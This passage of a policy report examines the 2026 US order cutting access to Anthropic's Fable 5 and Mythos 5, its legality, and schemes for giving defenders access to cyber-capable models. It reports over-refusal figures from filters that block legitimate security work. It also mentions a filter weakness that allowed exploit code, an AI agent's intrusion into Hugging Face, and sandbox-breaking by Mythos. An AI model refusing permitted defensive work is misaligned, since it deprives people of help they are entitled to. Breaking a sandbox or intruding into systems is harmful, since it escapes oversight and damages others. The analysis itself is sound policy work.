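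If those results are right, the report did not show anyone getting a hacking ability that only Fable 5 had. The results do not fully settle whether somebody could have used the same weakness for harder tasks. Anthropic says nobody could have, but it ran the tests itself and wanted to sell the model again. Its first statement also mentioned only minor, previously known flaws and did not mention the exploit code.

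Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, agreed that it described defensive work. Anthropic says government testers found its safeguards extremely strong before and after the changes it made in June. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders check this claim.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating such weaknesses. Its proposal would rate a weakness by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could discover the method. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. If officials and companies had already agreed on a scale like this, they would at least have known what they disagreed about.

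### The government's reasons and the objections

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Sacks said the weakness could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used it. No evidence for this has become public, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

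The fear itself was reasonable, because a foreign spy agency would have obvious uses for a model so good at writing exploits. A government that learns of a serious weakness may also need to act before Congress can pass a law. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, and nearly 150 people eventually signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open models were only months behind. In their view, the order took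 a tool from defenders while attackers used something nearly as capable.

SC Media also reports criticism of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer who also opposed the order, complained that some of the signatories had described Mythos as a grave threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders would still not have Mythos if the government lifted the order.

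Ottenheimer's complaint matters beyond this dispute because, if Mythos-class models add little to what attackers already have, the case for an enterprise-only release is weak too. The signatories could answer that the order covered Fable 5, whose filters blocked most of the dangerous abilities, but that defence does not work for Mythos 5.

### Was it a "kill switch"?

Many European politicians thought Washington had used a "kill switch", a way of turning off technology that other countries depend on. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was now as essential as electricity, and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the European Union had to negotiate with the White House for access to a private company's product.

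The law professor Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the United States deliberately aimed a kill switch at Europe. His view fits what happened on 12 June, when Americans lost the models at the same moment as everyone else. It fits the period from 26 to 30 June less well, because selected American organisations could then use Mythos 5 while European partners in the same programme could not. Whether or not Washington planned to favour its own companies, a European bank would still have been without access.

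### Who lost access?

| Group | Lost on 12 June | Got it back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Fable 5 | From 1 July |
| Over 100 US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos 5 after approval on 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, including all foreign ones | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos 5 after 30 June at the earliest |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Mythos 5 after 26 June, Fable 5 after 30 June |
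| Attackers using other models | Nothing | – |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the number of American organisations in the first group to regain access. If most of them were among Glasswing's roughly 200 members, up to half of the members had to wait longer.

The harm to defenders was smaller than the number of people who lost access suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals or companies can have come to depend on it. Its filters already redirected most cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. People who used Fable 5 for security work therefore lost a better assistant for general programming, but not much hacking ability. Glasswing partners and the NSA's red teams lost more when Mythos 5 was switched off, though some partners kept the preview version.

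Attackers probably lost little too. Anyone misusing Fable 5 through an ordinary account lost access along with everyone else, as did a Chinese group, if the government was right about it. But Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, could reproduce what Amazon had found. Moussouris says Chinese developers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. She gives no evidence, though they had little reason to stop.

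The partners that returned first lost about two weeks of access under the order. If Mythos 5 was as far ahead of other models as Mythos Preview had been, that is roughly a fifteenth of the head start. That loss is modest, but defenders could not have known on 12 June that the interruption would end so soon.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second allows BIS to require a licence when an item is too likely to reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick used the second power to cover every foreign person, including citizens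 of America's closest allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

Anthropic also probably had not exported anything. When a person in Paris uses Fable 5, they send text to Anthropic's computers and receive text in return, but the model's weights stay where they are. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

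Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might try to control.

| What the government controls | Who would feel it | How well it fits the law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who might receive a copy | Best |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who get those answers | Arguable |
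| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

The order took the third approach. The government's best defence is probably that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy some of the technology just by using the model. The Harvard Law Review doubts this defence would succeed, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from them.

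In a letter published on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Lutnick had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires for new controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that letters of this kind did not need such review. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

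A court might have settled some of this, but no judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the order went beyond the government's legal powers and restricted "informational materials". The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

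The critics seem to have the stronger legal argument, at least about remote access. But to prove it, a developer would have to risk criminal penalties or keep its model offline until a court ruled. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the supposedly voluntary path in the president's order of 2 June.

### What the older cases can teach

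The drafters of the 2013 Wassenaar control wanted to stop spyware companies, but the control also covered people who report flaws. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in June, when Anthropic trained a new filter to satisfy the government. The filter stops the reported method more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic admits that the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, which make up much of defenders' work.

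The 2017 exemptions solved this problem because they depended on why someone was sharing the information. A filter can seldom distinguish requests by purpose without information about who is making them.

Exceptions most help organisations that have lawyers to use them. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that might call the models, check which foreign employees and contractors could reach them, and record when they cut off access. A large bank can assign a team to this, but a four-person testing firm would have to stop its paid work to do it.

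The exception of 26 June was even narrower. It let a listed company's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it did not cover foreign volunteers who maintain code the company depends on, because they are not its employees. A project like curl probably could not have been listed, because it is not a legal entity.

The 1990s are a poorer guide to whether a control will work, because people could copy encryption software. In 1995 the creators of PGP, a well-known encryption program, published its source code as a book, since the rules did not cover printed matter. In Europe, volunteers later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. People use a hosted model without having a copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off everyone outside the company from Fable 5 in one evening.

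Hosting also makes mistakes easier to undo. Export-era encryption settings were still on millions of servers 15 years after the rule changed because each server's owner had to remove them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services in a day, and if the new filter proves too strict, Anthropic can loosen it for everyone at once.

The government has the strongest practical control over hosted models, where its legal authority is weakest. Its legal authority over weights is stronger, but a licence requirement can't bring them back once a developer publishes them. Controls on weights could still help to prevent theft or a transfer to a foreign data centre. Rozenshtein warns that these controls would also keep many of the developers' own foreign researchers away from the models, including some who are needed to make the models safer.

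Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models it covers. This would be fairer than a private letter, but BIS would have to keep revising the thresholds as models improve. In June an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, but by November OpenAI had a stronger model.

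## Which other ways of sharing access are there?

Eleven months before Project Glasswing began, the think tank IAPS proposed a way to give defenders better AI tools than attackers have. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access". It criticises developers for restricting models based on how someone might misuse them, without asking which defenders could use them safely.

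The paper describes three policies. Under "promote access", a developer makes a fairly weak model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", vetted defenders can do more with the model than the public can. Under "deny by default", only a select few can use it, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

To choose between them, a developer grades each of the model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The highest grade becomes the model's overall grade, so a model with a 2 in one skill and a 5 in another is a 5. The developer then grades possible users on maturity (how well they protect themselves and whether they can put the model to use) and criticality (how much other people depend on them).

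Large software makers such as Apple and Microsoft score high on both, and the paper ranks them first for access, alongside important organisations with few security staff, such as energy and water companies. Security researchers come next, because they can fix problems for everyone even if few people depend on their own systems.

This ranking can conflict with the paper's strong recommendation to give advanced capabilities only to defenders that meet minimum standards for security, compliance and readiness. A developer could rank a water company near the top and then have to turn it away. The paper proposes reaching such organisations through the companies that sell them security products.

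### What has happened to the idea since?

Glasswing closely resembles the paper's example of a "rapid response force" of major software and security companies. Two of the paper's contributors noted the resemblance in June but thought Glasswing fell short. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that restricting a model only gives defenders more time, and that somebody still has to decide which of them need help first, turn the model into tools they can run, and send people to install them. It calls for the US government to organise this as it organised the rush for Covid-19 vaccines. One American health research programme already works roughly this way, spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals' systems.

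Price is another obstacle. Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. A utility with thousands of devices to watch may get more protection from a cheap model that runs all day than from a few hours of an expensive one.

The best evidence that early access helps its recipients comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large American technology firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. Relative to those firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers exploited as many flaws within a month as before, so the extra disclosures did not give them more to use, and the share of flaws exploited fell by about two-thirds.

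Firms outside the programme may have gained a little too. Mosk found that independent bug hunters reported about half as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and more in other firms' code. But some of the gap may have other causes, because Chinese and Russian firms differ from American ones in more than their access to Mythos. For example, they face different laws on reporting flaws.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues against letting one vendor choose who gets access. If only a small group can use a model, few defenders benefit and outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The paper argues that schemes like OpenAI's, which verify users' identities and monitor what they do, are better.

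### Six schemes on four tests

| Scheme | Whom it reaches | Misuse it allows | Main cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | Tens to hundreds of organisations | Little, unless someone steals an account | Everyone else waits | The developer |
| Verified users | Thousands who can prove who they are | Some, by dishonest members or thieves | Vetting and monitoring | The developer, by published rules |
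| Output-only access | Customers with code to scan | Finding flaws in other people's code | Scans, and staff to read the results | The developer or a product's maker |
| Public scanning service | Projects that cannot scan for themselves | Leaks, or secret use by spies | Public money for scans and staff | A public body |
| General access with safeguards | Almost everyone | Whatever gets past the filters | Blocked honest work | The developer, by setting the filters |
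| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Anything the model can do | Hardware, and no way to undo a release | Each user |

Developers can use several of these schemes at once, and by the autumn Anthropic was using four. They could also add a published end date, an appeals process or an independent selection body to any scheme that leaves people out.

### Giving out the results but not the model

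With output-only access, a customer gets what a model finds but cannot talk to the model. Since 21 August, Claude Security has offered Mythos 5 this way to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

1. An administrator switches the tool on, and a user chooses a code repository.
2. Mythos 5 searches the code. The user cannot give it other instructions.
3. The tool lists its findings, each with the type of flaw, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix.
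4. The user can open Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the fix with whichever models the company already has. A person must approve every patch.

The customer never gets a chance to ask Mythos for an exploit, which is why Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access.

A dishonest customer could still use the tool to find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic intends it for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source library into a repository. The customer might then receive a list of flaws that the library's maintainers don't know about, sorted by severity, with fixes that point to the faulty lines. The customer would need another model or a skilled person to write the exploits. Output-only access therefore withholds exploit writing, which Mythos does best, but still shares much of its ability to find flaws.

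A better remedy than banning scans of other people's code would be to keep records of who scanned what and pass serious findings in public code to the maintainers, so that no customer could keep those findings secret. A ban would stop honest firms from checking the libraries inside their products.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November, Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program. A ten-person software firm on a cheaper plan still had to find another route. Anthropic's announcement does not explain why Enterprise customers came first. They were already testing Claude Security with other models and could pay for large scans. A company with a contract is also easier to trace than a stranger with a new account. This is a real but modest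 safety reason, because the product was designed to be safe in more people's hands.

Access may also come through another company's product. Anthropic now lets approved members of its programme apply to sell defensive tools built on Mythos, and aims to decide on each application within about a week. It does not yet accept tools that let customers prompt the model.

### Could scanning be a public service?

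Some maintainers will never have time to run a scan or deal with its results. A public body could do both for them. One precedent is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran until August 2025. The competing systems could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source projects by themselves, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

As a rough estimate, if the service scanned 1,000 projects at $20,000 each, about what Anthropic spent on its search of OpenBSD, the scans would cost $20 million. If each scan produced 45 reports, as curl's did, and a specialist needed three hours to check each report, the checking would take 135,000 hours, or about 75 people working for a year. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner covers the scans but not the staff needed to check the reports.

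The most serious danger is that the service would hold details of many unfixed flaws in widely used software. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a similar service for models too dangerous to share, in which the operator, perhaps a government, would test other organisations' defences for them. It acknowledges that these organisations may worry about intelligence agencies turning the discovered flaws into weapons. A civilian agency with a legal duty to report every flaw to the software's maintainer would be a safer operator than the NSA.

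### End dates and appeals

Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. They estimate that open models usually lag by about eight months. A developer could announce at the start how much of the buffer it will reserve for selected partners.

Anthropic was vaguer about timing. On 9 June it wrote that it would "soon" expand access to Mythos 5 through a broader programme, and on 21 August it promised changes over "the coming weeks". Applications opened on 6 October. If a small security firm had known that date in June, it could have decided whether to wait or buy something else.

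Nobody can be sure in advance that a model will be safe to share by a given date, so a developer could allow itself one short extension if it published its reasons, much as Google's Project Zero gives vendors up to 14 extra days. It could also end the restricted period early if an equally capable open model appeared, because restricting access would then protect little. The time limit would have to apply to a level of ability rather than a single model, because otherwise each new version would start another restricted period.

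Published criteria help only if somebody checks that the developer follows them. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply, but it also judges the new application. Applicants who ask for too high a tier get a lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of their request. A proper appeal would give the applicant a reason and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. This would take staff time, and very detailed reasons would help impostors work out what to fake. A short explanation, such as a failure to confirm the firm's registration, would reveal much less.

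### Letting an independent body choose

Anthropic has raised the possibility of handing Glasswing over to an independent body that would include public-sector organisations. An April summary by Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes this as a medium-term move with no timetable. In October, Anthropic was still choosing Glasswing's users itself.

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* argues that genuinely independent governance could restore trust in American AI. An independent body would also have less reason to favour big customers or turn away competitors, because it would earn nothing from the model and sell no scanner. It could choose a library because thousands of products depend on it, even if the library's maintainers had never heard of the programme.

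The developer would probably keep some control, since it has to watch for misuse. It could set the security requirements, limit the number of users to what it can supervise, and let the body choose who gets access. The arrangement would fail if the body's members were the same large companies that got access in April, so maintainers, hospitals and small firms would need seats on it. The developer could also ignore any choice it disliked unless a law or contract bound it.

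Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would give the US government a leading role, because it has secret intelligence about threats and knows which systems its agencies depend on. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, fears that officials would choose badly and that companies would spend money on lobbyists instead of security.

### The case for letting everyone in

The R Street Institute would rather developers did not select who gets access. It argues that attackers will get strong models anyway, so restrictions mainly hurt the defenders who are left out. In its example, a bank and a criminal have the same model, but the bank can search its own source code, which the criminal cannot see, and once the bank has fixed a flaw, nobody can use it again.

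This argument is good for code that the bank wrote and kept private. It is weaker for the open-source libraries inside the bank's systems, because the criminal can read those too, and for bought software, where the bank has to wait for its supplier.

General access with safeguards is meant to give criminals less help than banks, but the filters cannot be exact. In its June account of Fable 5, Anthropic explains that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that honest users would find it frustrating.

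### How much honest security work do safeguards block?

The most detailed figures on refusals come from older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American contest in which students defend live networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused much more often for some of the most important work.

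| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, so some students may have got a little help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed that explanation from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse such requests because attackers make the same claims. This is a strong argument for checking identity outside the conversation, since anyone can type that they work in security.

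Figures for current models are less precise. Anthropic says Fable 5 passed fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model, but that figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about hacking. The filter could therefore interrupt a much larger share of security work. If 4% of sessions were security work and the filter interrupted 80% of those, the interruptions would affect only 3.2% of all sessions. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner who read the 5% as the rate of mistakes and whose team saw far more legitimate security requests blocked.

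In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, and users made similar requests of both models, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks did not improve safety.

### The case for open weights

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. Its staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agent had done. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that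 the intruder was an OpenAI agent and that the team had wanted to use Anthropic's Opus.

Using an open model also kept the records, which contained stolen passwords and keys, inside the company. No government or developer can switch off a copy that a defender already has, which mattered to people who had lost access to Fable 5 a month earlier. Hugging Face advises defenders to test an open model before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

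One objection is that attackers get the same model. Supporters reply that attackers already have models that are nearly as capable. The R Street Institute cites a test by AISLE in which all eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE gave the models the relevant code, so they only had to spot the flaw in it.

*Asymmetry by Design* sensibly argues that where open models already match a new one, restricting it protects nobody, and the developer should get it to as many defenders as possible. Open models did not match Mythos Preview in April. Open weights also help small defenders less than one might expect, because the strongest models need expensive computers and many users can run only small models.

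### Two maintainers and one library

Suppose two volunteers maintain a library that reads image files and is included in thousands of products. The volunteers have six free hours a week between them. A good scan would produce 45 reports, one of which describes a serious flaw. Each report takes three hours to check, and fixing the serious flaw takes another six.

If access went only to **selected partners**, the pair would almost certainly not be among them. If a partner used the library and reported only the serious flaw, the pair could fix it in nine hours of work, or a week and a half. They would hear nothing if no partner looked at the library.

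As **verified users**, both could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with a photo ID and might get an answer in two days. They would have to pay to use Mythos, and could use it to find and confirm flaws but not to develop exploits.

**Output-only access** through Claude Security would require an Enterprise plan, which two volunteers are unlikely to buy. OSS Scanner is free, but it would send them all 45 reports unreviewed. If the severity ratings didn't help, they would reach the serious flaw after 23 reports on average. Working through those reports and fixing the flaw would take them 75 hours, spread over twelve and a half weeks.

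A **public scanning service** would check the reports first and send the two volunteers only the serious one, with a tested patch. They might need just a week to review and release the patch. An independent body could add the library to the service's list based on how many products depend on it, so the volunteers would not have to apply.

With **general access**, they could immediately get help searching their code and writing the fix. If they asked for an exploit to prove the flaw was real, the filter would probably pass the request to a weaker model.

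**Open weights** would let them do everything without asking anyone for permission, if they could afford the computers. But an attacker could download the same model on the same day and search the same public code, and would have more time for it than their six hours a week.
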